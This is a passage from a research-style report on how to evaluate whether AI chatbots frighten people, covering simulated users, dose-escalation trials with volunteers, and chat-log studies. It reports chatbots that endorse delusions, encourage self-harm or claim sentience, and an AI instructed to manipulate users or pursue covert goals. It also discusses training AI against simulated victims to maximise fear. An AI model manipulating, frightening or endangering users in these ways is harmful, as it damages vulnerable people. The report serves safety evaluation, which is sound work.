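At dose 6, one curve predicts moderate unease and the other predicts near terror. Testing a million people at doses 1 and 2 would make the figures of 5 and 10 more precise but would not help the evaluator choose between the curves.

Steep curves are plausible. Volunteers tolerated 7.5% carbon dioxide, for example, but most could not bear 10% for long. Fear of an AI could rise suddenly when people start to believe the threat, and mild tests might never reach that point. The curve could also flatten if people stopped listening or decided the threat was absurd, and then even the steady curve would overestimate the fear.

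Real threats also have no standard dose scale. A chatbot's use of someone's first name might be dose 2 for one person and dose 4 for another who has had a stalker. Burger's task was much easier because his scale was in volts and Milgram had already tested it up to the maximum.

Testing slightly higher doses would make the two curves easier to distinguish, but it could also frighten participants much more. If individual fear scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an evaluator would need about 500 people at dose 3 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the curves, but just over 30 at dose 4. Other curves could still agree up to dose 4 and diverge later. And if the steep curve is correct, the people tested at dose 4 would already be as frightened as the steady curve predicts for the kidnapping call.

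## Can simulated users stand in for frightened people?

Simulated users can help an evaluator find frightening behaviour in an AI, and they may be good enough to compare two systems that differ a lot. There is no good evidence that they can predict how afraid real people would be. The comparisons between simulations and people discussed below concern customer service, persuasion and obedience, not acute fear.

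A simulated user is a language model prompted to play a person in conversation with the AI under test. The AI can threaten a simulated user without frightening a human volunteer. The method is also cheap enough to repeat for every new version of a chatbot.

### How the method works

The evaluator writes a persona, such as a nurse who lives alone and once had a stalker. A language model plays the nurse and fills in a questionnaire about how she feels. It then talks to the AI under test for a set number of turns and fills in the questionnaire again. The evaluator subtracts the first score from the second, then repeats the process with other personas.

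*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test four popular characters on Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional companions. The characters were a demon, the Joker, a sadistic villain called Sukuna and a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov. Each appeared in two conversational styles, one quick and witty, the other more strategic. OpenAI's GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis, using anonymised profiles that clinical psychologists had curated.

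Each condition had its own clinical scale. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, and scores run from 0 to 27. The Peters Delusions Inventory (PDI) covers unusual beliefs and how distressing, absorbing and convincing they are. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) covers symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations and emotional withdrawal. Qiu and colleagues adapted the PANSS so that the simulated patient could score itself.

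For each condition, every character had eight ten-round conversations with each of three simulated patients. After the third round, another model could steer the conversation towards sensitive topics to see whether the character would misbehave. After each conversation, the simulated patient retook the test with the transcript in its prompt.

Qiu and colleagues counted any rise in the score as deterioration:

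deterioration rate = (conversations after which the score was higher) / (all conversations)

| Condition the model played | Quick, witty style | Strategic style |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Delusion | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Psychosis | 47.9% | 39.6% |

The abstract reports deterioration in "more than 34.4%" of simulations, but that figure is the lowest of these six averages. The rate across all 576 conversations was about 59%.

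Even the lowest figure is hard to interpret, because a rise of a single point counts as deterioration. In the strategic style, 44.8% of depression scores rose, but only 10.4% rose by the five points that clinicians consider meaningful. The study also had no comparison with a bland, friendly character. If scores stayed the same a fifth of the time and were otherwise equally likely to drift up or down, 40% of patients would count as deteriorating even after a harmless chat. Qiu and colleagues set the model to give repeatable answers during the tests, which reduces this drift, but adding any transcript to the prompt could still change the answers.

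The delusion scores rose after more than nine conversations in ten, which may mean that the characters harm people with delusions, or that GPT-4o tends to give higher scores the second time. The depression results raise a similar doubt. The PHQ-9 asks about symptoms over the past two weeks, such as poor sleep. Ten rounds of chat can't change those, so a simulated patient whose score jumps isn't answering the questions as written. Comparing the scores with those of real patients would help, but Qiu and colleagues did not do this.

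An evaluator could adapt the method to fear by replacing the PHQ-9 with the state scale of the STAI, which measures how people feel right now. That would fix the problem with the two-week period but not the other problems.

### Tests built from real cases

Personas written from imagination may miss the ways chatbots actually hurt people. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. GPT-5 identified what the chatbot did in each case and what happened to the person, then wrote variations for users of different ages, sexes and incomes, which produced 2,160 scenarios.

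One of the original cases involved a 35-year-old man who became attached to a chatbot and turned aggressive when the service changed. In one variation, an adult suspects that the neighbours mean harm, and the AI accepts that the threat is real and suggests being proactive. The AI makes no threat itself, but a chatbot can frighten people simply by agreeing that they are in danger.

Four language models went through every scenario, for a total of 157,054 turns. A fifth model judged whether each reply made harm more likely, less likely or neither. After the opening turns, which only set the scene, it judged that 37% of replies made harm more likely and 53% made it less likely.

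The judge scored the AI's replies rather than the simulated user's state, so this doesn't mean that 37% of users would be harmed. The simulated user's messages followed clinical models of how each condition gets worse, so the user deteriorated however well the AI behaved. The judge also saw each turn without the earlier conversation. This could be a serious weakness in a test of fear, because "See you at six" is harmless on its own but menacing if the user has just mentioned getting home at six.

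MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a newer and broader test from some of the same researchers. It covers 809 kinds of good and bad behaviour, with six scenarios for each. The researchers ran ten AI models through every scenario, producing 48,540 conversations. The simulated users make typing errors, as people do, and secretly try to push the AI towards failure. They must also raise certain points at planned moments, so that every AI faces roughly the same test.

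The researchers checked this benchmark more thoroughly than most benchmarks are checked. Their own experts rated 81% of a sample of conversations as realistic, and a majority of outside experts agreed with the automated judge 83% of the time. But the outside experts often disagreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 depending on the behaviour, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

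MIT Media Lab warns that the scores do not directly measure effects on users. The realism ratings don't measure those effects either, since a simulated conversation can read like a real one even if a real person would have felt something different.

### Why researchers seldom study people directly

A survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics suggests that researchers use simulations more to save time and money than to avoid harming people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked how much various barriers had affected their research on human beings, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Complying with ethics rules averaged 1.0 overall and 1.6 among technical researchers.

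Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 researchers. One had lost a grant and abandoned a brain-science study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another put the cost of computational work at under $1,000 a paper. Some gave reasons unrelated to money. Companies update their models too often for researchers to test each version on people, and one interviewee's adviser opposed working with human subjects.

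The survey's respondents generally valued research on people more than they practised it. They were mostly academics, and many came from a single conference, so they may not represent the companies that run most safety tests. The survey also asked about research on people in general, most of which is harmless. Ethics rules would surely be a bigger obstacle to a study that set out to terrify its participants. But researchers could induce mild frights with consent, so ethics rules don't explain why there is so little evidence on whether simulated users react to mild frights as people do.

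### What would a good simulation have to predict?

Simulated users can match the average fear that people report but miss the extreme fear of one person. In an invented example, ten people talk to chatbot A. Nine rate their fear at 10 out of 100 and the tenth rates it at 100, so the average is 19. Ten other people talk to chatbot B, and all rate their fear at 25. An evaluator then runs ten simulated users with each chatbot, and every simulated user rates A at 19 and B at 25.

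The simulation matched both averages exactly, so it correctly ranked B as more frightening on average. But its prediction for A was wrong for every individual, and it missed the one person who was terrified. If that person matters most, the evaluator was wrong to approve A over B.

### Matching the average

Some of the early enthusiasm for simulated people came from attempts to reproduce famous experiments. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher and colleagues had a language model play participants in Milgram's obedience study. The model wrote what each participant did next, and a further step classified the action as obeying or refusing. If participants refused, the simulated experimenter urged them to continue with Milgram's prompts.

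They also ran a variation in which the victim was a driver instead of a learner. They plotted Milgram's results next to the points at which simulated participants stopped, but cautioned that the two were not directly comparable.

Even if simulated users reproduced Milgram's results, that would be weak evidence that the method works, because a language model's training data probably includes many textbook accounts of them. Knowing the results would also have helped the psychiatrists who expected 1 participant in 1,000 to reach 450 volts. Changing the victim to a driver makes it harder for the model to repeat the textbook answer, but the story is still recognisable. A model has no textbook answer to repeat when an evaluator asks about a new kind of frightening chatbot, so success with Milgram is little indication of how well the method would work there.

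A better check is to have people and models do the same new task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers who wanted an AI agent's help with tasks such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same agent.

For each feature of behaviour, such as politeness or complaints, the researchers compared how common it was among people and among simulated users:

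similarity = 100 × (2 × smaller figure) / (sum of both figures)

If 20% of people's messages expressed frustration and 5% of simulated users' messages did, the similarity score would be 40. Zhou and colleagues combined these scores with measures of how closely simulated users matched people's success rates and ratings of the service. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 overall, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

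The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people would push back. They also rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1's overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models specially trained to imitate people did worse than the best general ones.

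These faults would matter in a test of fear. A simulated user who never gets annoyed may keep chatting politely with a menacing AI when a real person would have quit after two messages. The evaluator would then record a longer exposure to threats than real people would tolerate, and perhaps a calmer reaction to each threat.

The comparison may make the models seem more like real users than they are, because the people were acting too. Someone paid to pretend that an airline has cancelled their flight is probably less angry than someone stranded at the airport. As in other role-play, nobody knows how much weaker the acted emotion was.

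Automated scoring can also obscure the differences between simulated and real users. *ToolTurns* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of the users' side of various dialogues. Simulated users averaged 0.851, while a reference set averaged 0.772. The paper attributes the difference partly to longer conversations and to wordy, cooperative messages that the scoring model favoured, and does not conclude that the simulated users were more human. An evaluator who chose a simulator by such a score could select one that is unrealistically pleasant.

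### Ranking two AIs

For many decisions, an evaluator only needs to know which of two systems is worse. This is easier, because a simulation that doubles every score still ranks the systems correctly.

DeepMind's manipulation study offers some support for using simulated users. Besides testing real participants, Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations in which simulated participants discussed public policy with the AI. The four personas combined high or low knowledge of the subject with high or low resistance to the AI's advice. An LLM judge counted the AI's replies that contained at least one manipulative tactic.

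| What the researchers told the AI | Replies with a tactic, real participants | Replies with a tactic, simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a covert goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The AI manipulated people far more often in the simulated conversations than in the real ones, but the two conditions ranked in the same order. Akbulut and colleagues think the rates probably differed because real and simulated participants behave differently. One possible reason is that the instructions for all four personas described someone interested in the arguments. Some real participants surely just wanted to finish and get paid, which would have given the AI fewer opportunities to manipulate them.

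This ranking was fairly easy because the researchers had told the AI to manipulate people in only one of the two conditions. It also concerned the AI's behaviour, not people's reactions. In the policy experiments, the extra manipulation had little effect on real participants, so a correct ranking of tactics would have been a poor guide to their effects.

Rankings of models with similar scores are less reliable. When MIT Media Lab researchers varied how they weighted and sampled their tests, broad groupings of models held up, but some neighbouring models changed places. This only tested whether the simulation's results were consistent with each other.

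A simulation can rank systems wrongly if it exaggerates some kinds of threat more than others. Suppose a chatbot that makes crude death threats raises simulated users' fear by 40 points but real users' fear by only 20, because people find it absurd. Another chatbot calmly mentions details of the user's life that it shouldn't know. It raises simulated fear by 15 points and real fear by 50, because the simulated user has no real life to worry about. An evaluator relying on the simulation would wrongly conclude that the first chatbot was far more frightening. Simulated users are plausibly worst at reacting realistically to threats that depend on having a home, a family or a past.

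### Predicting one person's reaction

Some of the best evidence on individuals comes from research on persuasion. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday questions, for example whether to start investing. In some conditions, the AI had a hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investments. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

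Four language models then read each conversation, along with the person's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.38 to 0.46, which is well above chance and far better than existing tools for detecting manipulation in text. Most of those tools had no significant correlation with how much people's beliefs changed.

The predictions are still not very accurate. The best correlation accounts for only about 21% of the variation between people. The best model's typical error was about 20 points. Predicting the average change for everyone, without using the conversations at all, would have given a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes.

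The results also show that a model that predicts the average change well may not predict individual changes well. Without background information about participants, DeepSeek-V3.1 misjudged the average change by 0.13 points, the smallest error of any model, but its predictions had the lowest correlation with individual changes. Adding demographics and personality scores helped DeepSeek somewhat and made little difference to the other models, so more detailed personas may not help much.

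These models had an easier task than a simulated user does, because they read what a real person had written, which could include signs of doubt or agreement. A simulated user has to generate the person's messages as well as the final rating. But opinions may be harder to predict than fear, since some things frighten nearly everyone. A similar study using mildly unsettling conversations could test this.

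### Rare and extreme reactions

The most important safety question may be whether 1 user in 1,000 would have a panic attack, and none of these comparisons provides much evidence about that. Shen and colleagues avoided severe scenarios to protect their participants, and they acknowledge that their data may understate what happens when more is at stake.

If simulated users are more alike than real ones, as Zhou and colleagues found in customer service, even a million of them may never produce the reaction that one real person in a thousand would have. EmoAgent had only three simulated patients per condition, so its hundreds of conversations covered very little of the variety among patients.

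An evaluator can ask a model to play a user who panics easily, and it will probably do so. This may show how the AI being tested treats a person in distress, which is worth knowing. But it can't show how many real users would panic, because the evaluator decided how many panicky personas to include, and choosing a realistic number would require already knowing the answer.

### Frightened words are not fear

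A language model can fill in the STAI, an anxiety questionnaire, and its score may well rise after it reads about something horrible. The rise is evidence about how the model answers after reading such a text. This could be useful if the model's answers matched those of real people, but the rise alone doesn't show that they do.

How much distress a model expresses also depends on how its developers trained it. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and kept rejecting their answers. After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with the largest Gemma model tested contained strong expressions of frustration or despair, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The researchers then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers, which cut its overall rate of highly frustrated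 responses from 35% to 0.3%.

Soligo and colleagues tested models speaking as themselves, not playing a frightened user, so the differences between models may be smaller in a simulation. But the study still gives evaluators reason to worry that the same threat could score as terrifying or trivial depending on which company's model plays the victim. At a minimum, evaluators should repeat the test with several models. The researchers leave open whether any of these models feels distress, but even if one did, measuring its distress would not be the same as measuring a person's.

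An online game shows how arbitrary a fear score can be. *Spook the Machine* (Brinkmann, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) invited the public to frighten AI characters around Halloween 2024. Each character had a phobia, such as losing its data or its network connection. The 832 participants generated or uploaded images, and GPT-4o, playing the character, rated how strongly each image triggered the phobia, from 0 to 100.

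The researchers adjusted the threshold so that about 30% of attempts to scare the characters succeeded. That rate therefore reflects the game's design and does not measure how easily anything is frightened. After a successful scare, some characters pleaded for mercy, while others gave a cold analysis. The two groups had almost identical fear scores because the researchers had set the tone of the replies separately from the scores.

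The emotional language did seem to affect the human players. After a failed attempt, those facing an expressive character took a median of 70 seconds to try again, compared with 64 seconds for a neutral one. But the expressive replies were slightly longer, so reading time may explain part of the difference.

Brinkmann and colleagues do not claim that machines can feel fear, and they say that someone would need to check the scores against human judgments of spookiness. The characters were also not meant to represent people. A picture of an unplugged cable can be a good way to scare a character with a phobia of disconnection, but it would frighten few people.

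### The case for using simulations anyway

Simulated users are most defensible as a way to find bad behaviour rather than to measure its effects. A chatbot might threaten users only once in 10,000 conversations, and only after a long argument about money. Human testers could easily miss this, but a simulation can run 10,000 conversations overnight. An evaluator who then finds the threat in the worst transcripts can conclude that the company should fix the chatbot, even without trusting the simulated user's fear score.

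False alarms in this kind of screening only waste some of the reader's time, so the excess manipulation in DeepMind's simulated conversations matters less than it would if the evaluator wanted an accurate rate. Exaggeration may even help by bringing out behaviour that is rare in ordinary use.

Misses are more serious. If the simulated users are too polite to start the argument about money, the threat never appears. A frightening transcript is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the chatbot is safe.

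Simulations also seem reasonable for tracking large changes in one system over time. If an update raises the rate of threats in the same set of conversations from 1% to 15%, the company has good reason to delay its release, but a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% would be a weak reason.

### Training an AI against a simulated victim

An evaluator who wants to know how frightening an AI could be at its worst may be tempted to train it to be more frightening. The evaluator could use the simulated user's fear score as a reward, so that the AI learns by trial and error which messages raise the score. The evaluator would then be creating a dangerous ability as well as measuring it.

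Qiu and colleagues built a safeguard called EmoGuard, which reads a conversation every few turns and advises the AI character on how to respond. After a round of conversations with simulated patients, the system revised its advice using the conversations in which a patient's depression score had risen by at least three points. In the two settings they tested, the share of simulated patients who got substantially worse fell to zero. A similar system with the opposite goal could learn how to make simulated patients worse.

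Training against a simulation might produce only tricks that work on the simulation. EmoGuard may have this problem, because the researchers tested it on the same kind of simulated patients they used to improve it. An AI trained to cause fear might likewise learn that a strange phrase raises GPT-4o's score, even though people would just find the phrase odd.

Some of what a model learns from trying to frighten simulated users would probably work on people too. Language models learn about fear from human writing, and a message that names a user's child and the child's school is likely to score highly with both a simulated parent and a real one. Even a weak correlation between simulated and real fear could be enough to pick out messages that frighten people. Suppose the correlation across messages is only 0.4. An evaluator generates 1,000 messages and keeps the one with the highest simulated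 score, which will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, the expected real fear is 0.4 × 3.2, or about 1.3 standard deviations above average, which is higher than for about 90% of the messages.

A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in fear, so the simulation would poorly predict how frightening a given message is, though it would still be fairly good for finding a frightening one. The bell-curve assumption may fail at the extremes, where the top message is most likely to have scored high without being frightening, but an evaluator couldn't check this without showing the message to someone.

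Researchers have begun to test, in harmless settings, how well training against simulated users carries over to real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained a separate assistant against each of several simulated users, with LLM judges providing the rewards, and then asked real people which assistants they preferred. According to the paper, unrealistic behaviour by the simulated user does the most damage in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. A frightening conversation is also open-ended, so training an AI to frighten simulated users might carry over badly to real people. The trained AI would then be less dangerous, but it would also be a poor guide to the worst an AI could do to people.

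Nobody could responsibly train an AI to cause severe fear in simulated users and then test it on real people. An evaluator can avoid most of the risk by using simulated users only to test a fixed AI, never to provide a reward for training. Searching many messages for the most frightening ones carries some of the same danger even without training, so the evaluator should keep the messages it finds as secure as any other instructions for hurting people.

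## How could an evaluation be designed, and what could it establish?

An evaluator could compare two chatbots by testing them first without human subjects, then on small groups of volunteers, raising the intensity only while everyone recovers quickly. This could show which chatbot frightens people more under mild conditions, but it could not show how badly either could frighten someone or rule out rare severe reactions. The best evidence on those questions comes from people whom chatbots have already harmed.

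Suppose a company wants to know whether an update to its companion chatbot is more frightening than the current version. The company, its results and its thresholds are invented.

### Testing without human subjects

The company first scores what both versions write. It could adapt the method in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which replayed real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The model under test received a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which an LLM judge checked for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The company would instead use conversations in which a chatbot frightened someone.

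The models failed to discourage self-harm in suicidal users more often in longer conversations. The failure rate rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages, so the company should test long conversations as well as short ones.

The evaluation should also run the old and updated models on the same conversations. Delusional behaviour appeared in 86% of the original replies, most of which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, the figure was 50%. They had picked harmful conversations, so a second attempt was likely to look better. An update compared only with old transcripts could seem safer even if nothing had improved.

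Next, the company runs thousands of conversations with simulated users. The simulated users' fear scores may not match real people's, so the company uses the scores only to find the worst replies. If either version makes a convincing threat, the company should fix that version before any volunteer talks to it.

### Raising the intensity in steps

Each volunteer then chats with one version, chosen at random, for 15 minutes and rates their fear from 0 to 100 every few minutes. The company sets three levels in advance:

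- **Level 1:** The chatbot tells an eerie story.
- **Level 2:** The chatbot is cold and hostile about the volunteer's answers.
- **Level 3:** The chatbot hints that it has been watching the volunteer, using only details the volunteer supplied for the study.

Replies may not contain threats of violence or any mention of the volunteer's family. A filter and a staff member check each reply before the volunteer sees it. The company has to report how many replies they block, because blocking the update's worst replies would make it seem less frightening than it is.

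Early drug trials offer a model for deciding when to include more people or raise the dose. In 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy men a new antibody about ten minutes apart, and all six were soon in intensive care. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, revised in 2017, describes how to avoid harming a whole group at once. Researchers normally give each new dose to one person first, then wait and review the results before treating the rest of the group. They review the whole group's results before starting the next group, and they can't exceed a preset maximum without new approval.

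The guideline also tells researchers to stop dosing healthy volunteers after one serious reaction, or after severe reactions in two people in the same group, if the drug may be responsible. "Serious" refers to outcomes such as a stay in hospital, while "severe" refers to intensity. The company could define the two this way:

- **Serious:** The volunteer needs medical or psychiatric care, or has thoughts of self-harm.
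- **Severe:** The volunteer has a panic attack, rates their fear at 70 or more, or is still well above their starting level after 30 minutes.

At each level, one volunteer per version goes first, followed by nine more. If a stopping rule applies, the company can't repeat that level in the hope of a better result. It also has to consider the most frightened volunteer's response, not just the average response.

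These rules detect common reactions much more reliably than uncommon ones. Suppose a study stops if at least two people in a group of ten react severely. If 3 in 10 people would react severely at some level, the study would stop there about 85% of the time. If 1 in 10 would, it would stop only about 26% of the time.

Small groups also give imprecise estimates of risk. In a common design for cancer trials, researchers treat three patients at a time. They raise the dose if none has a serious side effect, treat three more at the same dose if one does, and stop if two do. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, note that a serious side effect in one of three patients is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.8% to 90.6%.

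The company should therefore not conclude much from which version triggers a stop. If both versions would cause severe reactions in 1 person in 10, exactly one of them would trigger the two-person rule about 39% of the time by chance.

Those cancer trials look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The European Medicines Agency considers this approach inappropriate for healthy volunteers, who have no illness that the drug might treat. By the same reasoning, the company shouldn't keep raising the intensity to find out how much fear people can stand. Even if every step goes well, the evaluation won't measure either chatbot's full capacity to frighten people.

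### Who can stop the study

The volunteer, the staff member watching the session and the ethics committee should each be able to stop a session or, where appropriate, the whole study. The company may also stop the study but should not be able to restart it, because the company has a product to release. A safety board of outside clinicians and statisticians should decide whether to restart, and the company should not be able to dismiss board members for an unwelcome decision.

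The board should also have to agree in writing before each increase in intensity. *Tolerogenic dendritic cell-based treatment for multiple sclerosis (MS)*, a plan for two early trials, requires every patient in a group to complete at least three months of follow-up before the dose goes up. The investigators and an independent board must also be satisfied with the safety results. Three months is probably longer than necessary after a mild fright, but a decision on the same afternoon would miss a volunteer who can't sleep that night. Two weeks between levels seems a reasonable compromise.

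### What volunteers agree to

The consent form says that the chatbot may be eerie or hostile, that it knows only what volunteers tell it, and that nobody will carry out anything it says. Volunteers read a sample reply from the highest level they may face before they decide whether to take part. Staff ask volunteers privately about panic attacks, stalking and violent partners, and exclude people at high risk.

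A stop button stays on the screen throughout. Pressing it ends the chat at once and connects the volunteer with a staff member. Volunteers don't have to give a reason for stopping, and their pay isn't reduced. Because a very frightened person may not press it, the session also ends automatically if a rating reaches 70 or the volunteer misses a rating.

In the debriefing, staff show volunteers which replies the researchers tried to provoke and where the chatbot got its information. They measure the volunteers' fear again and offer a call with a clinician to anyone who hasn't recovered. Interviewers who had no part in the sessions contact everyone after a day, two weeks and three months, including those who quit.

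### How many people the comparison needs

If both versions pass level 2, the company can compare them there in a larger experiment. The number of people it needs depends on the smallest difference it wants to detect. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size), the approximate formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

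Here d is the effect size, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power for safety studies, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. At 95% power, 1.64 replaces 0.84.

| Effect size (d) | Difference on the fear scale, if scores have a standard deviation of 20 | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
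|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 points | about 64 | about 105 |
| 0.2 | 4 points | about 393 | about 650 |

Gentler material will probably produce a smaller difference between the versions, so the company would have to expose more people to detect it, which could cancel out some of the benefit. Suppose 1 person in 100 reacts severely to stronger material and 1 in 500 to gentler material. To reach 80% power, a test with the stronger material would need 128 people and cause about 1.3 severe reactions on average, while one with the gentler material would need 786 and cause about 1.6.

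The company could use fewer people by having each volunteer talk to both versions on different days. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 34 people in total would be enough to detect an effect size of 0.5. But each of them would go through two frightening chats, and the first would make the second less surprising.

In this example, the company decides that a difference of 6 points (d = 0.3) would be enough to delay the update. It assigns 300 new volunteers to each version, which gives the test slightly more than 95% power to detect a difference of that size.

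### What no severe reactions would mean

Suppose none of the 300 people who talk to the update reacts severely. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that when nobody in a group of n people has a complication, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 people. If the true rate were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 300 reacted severely (0.99³⁰⁰).

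A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 severe reactions in a million users. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the company would need to test about 30,000 volunteers without a severe reaction.

Even the 1% limit applies only to people who are similar to the volunteers and face the same material. If 5% of real users had a history that would have excluded them from the study, and 10% of those users reacted severely, that group alone would have 5,000 severe reactions in a million users, none of which the experiment would detect.

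*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm. If ten of the 300 don't answer the follow-up calls, the company can't know that nobody had a severe reaction.

### What conversation logs can add

Chat logs record what chatbots said to people in ordinary use, including people no ethics committee would let a researcher frighten. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

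The researchers developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots said, and a language model applied them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its codes matched the majority judgment of human raters 78% of the time. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. One of the 19 people died by suicide. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages that the researchers checked by hand. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

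None of the codes covers fear, though three of the users felt they were being watched. An evaluator could add codes for threats by the chatbot and signs of fright in the user. These codes would still miss frightened users who simply closed the window.

The sample can't show how common any of this is, since people joined it because of harm and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group. If chatbots claim to be sentient just as often with users who come to no harm, the 21.2% figure does little to explain what went wrong. A better study would match each harmed user with several unharmed users of the same chatbot and compare what the chatbot said to the two groups.

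*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) partly addresses the selection problem by analysing conversations from two sources. Users of companion chatbots chose to donate some of them, and the rest came from 110 people whom researchers had asked to chat weekly for four weeks. The second group didn't select which conversations to share, but they were using a research chatbot and knew they were in a study.

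A company can avoid much of this selection by sampling its own logs at random. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company that employs several of them. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found six that involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The researchers calculate that Ash fails to offer these resources when they are needed in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But because only six conversations called for them, Ash could still fail up to about 39% of users who need help. A targeted search of 20,000 conversations was more informative. Clinicians confirmed 80 cases that a separate safety classifier had missed, and Ash had offered no crisis resources in three of them.

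Privacy limits what outsiders can check. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their logs but still decided not to release them in full. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that even fairly short conversations exposed substantial personal information.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, reduce the problem by labelling only the chatbot's replies. This could work well for counting threats, but it leaves out the user's words, which are the best evidence in a log that a threat frightened anyone.

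### Complaints and accounts from people already harmed

Complaints can alert a company to a danger it hadn't thought to test for. They are a poor way to estimate how often it occurs, because most people never complain and news coverage prompts others to complain. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators advise against calculating the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports.

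Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts reports of chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users in 2025. One database had 12 matching reports and another had 77. The paper treats such counts as a lower bound.

People who have been harmed can explain why they believed a chatbot and how long the effects lasted. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 written accounts collected by the Human Line Project, a support group. Clinicians identified anxiety in 21 accounts and persecutory beliefs, such as being watched or followed, in 40. Neither is the same as acute fear, but someone who believes they are in danger may well be terrified.

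Accounts differ greatly depending on who gives them. Social isolation appeared in 31% of the 95 first-hand accounts and 84% of the 90 accounts from relatives, partners and others. Relatives may notice what the person doesn't, or may write mainly about the worst cases. Where possible, an evaluator should interview both the affected person and people close to them, with the affected person's permission. All four deaths by suicide appeared in second-hand accounts, so interviewing only survivors would miss the worst outcomes.

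Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary warning signs, not evidence of how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it. Moore and colleagues also obtained logs through the Human Line Project, so some of the same people may appear in both studies.

Among people who reported how long they had used a chatbot, the median was 12 months. A 15-minute experiment can't reproduce a relationship that long, but the company could use these accounts to write better test conversations without exposing any volunteer to what those people went through.

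### Which claims the company could make

Suppose volunteers at level 2 rate their fear at 26 on average with the update and 20 with the current version, and nobody reacts severely. The company could then defend some claims but not others:

| Claim | Does the evaluation support it? |
|---|---|
| At level 2, the update frightens adults like the volunteers more than the current version does. | Yes. The difference is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 3. |
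| At level 2, the update would cause severe reactions in no more than about 1% of such adults. | Yes, with 95% confidence, if the follow-up reached everyone. |
| The update will frighten more users than the current version does. | Not without evidence of how often each version behaves this way in ordinary use. |
| At its worst, the update is more frightening than the current version. | No. The order could reverse at higher levels. |
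| The update can't terrify anyone. | No. The company deliberately avoided finding out. |
| The update is safe for people with a history of panic attacks or stalking. | No. The company excluded them. |

Even if the two averages had been the same, the company couldn't simply report "no difference". Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how small a difference would be negligible. With 300 people per version, identical averages would let the company rule out a difference of more than about 3 points at level 2. That result would be a reason not to delay the update over mild fear, but it would not justify releasing a version that had made convincing threats to simulated users.
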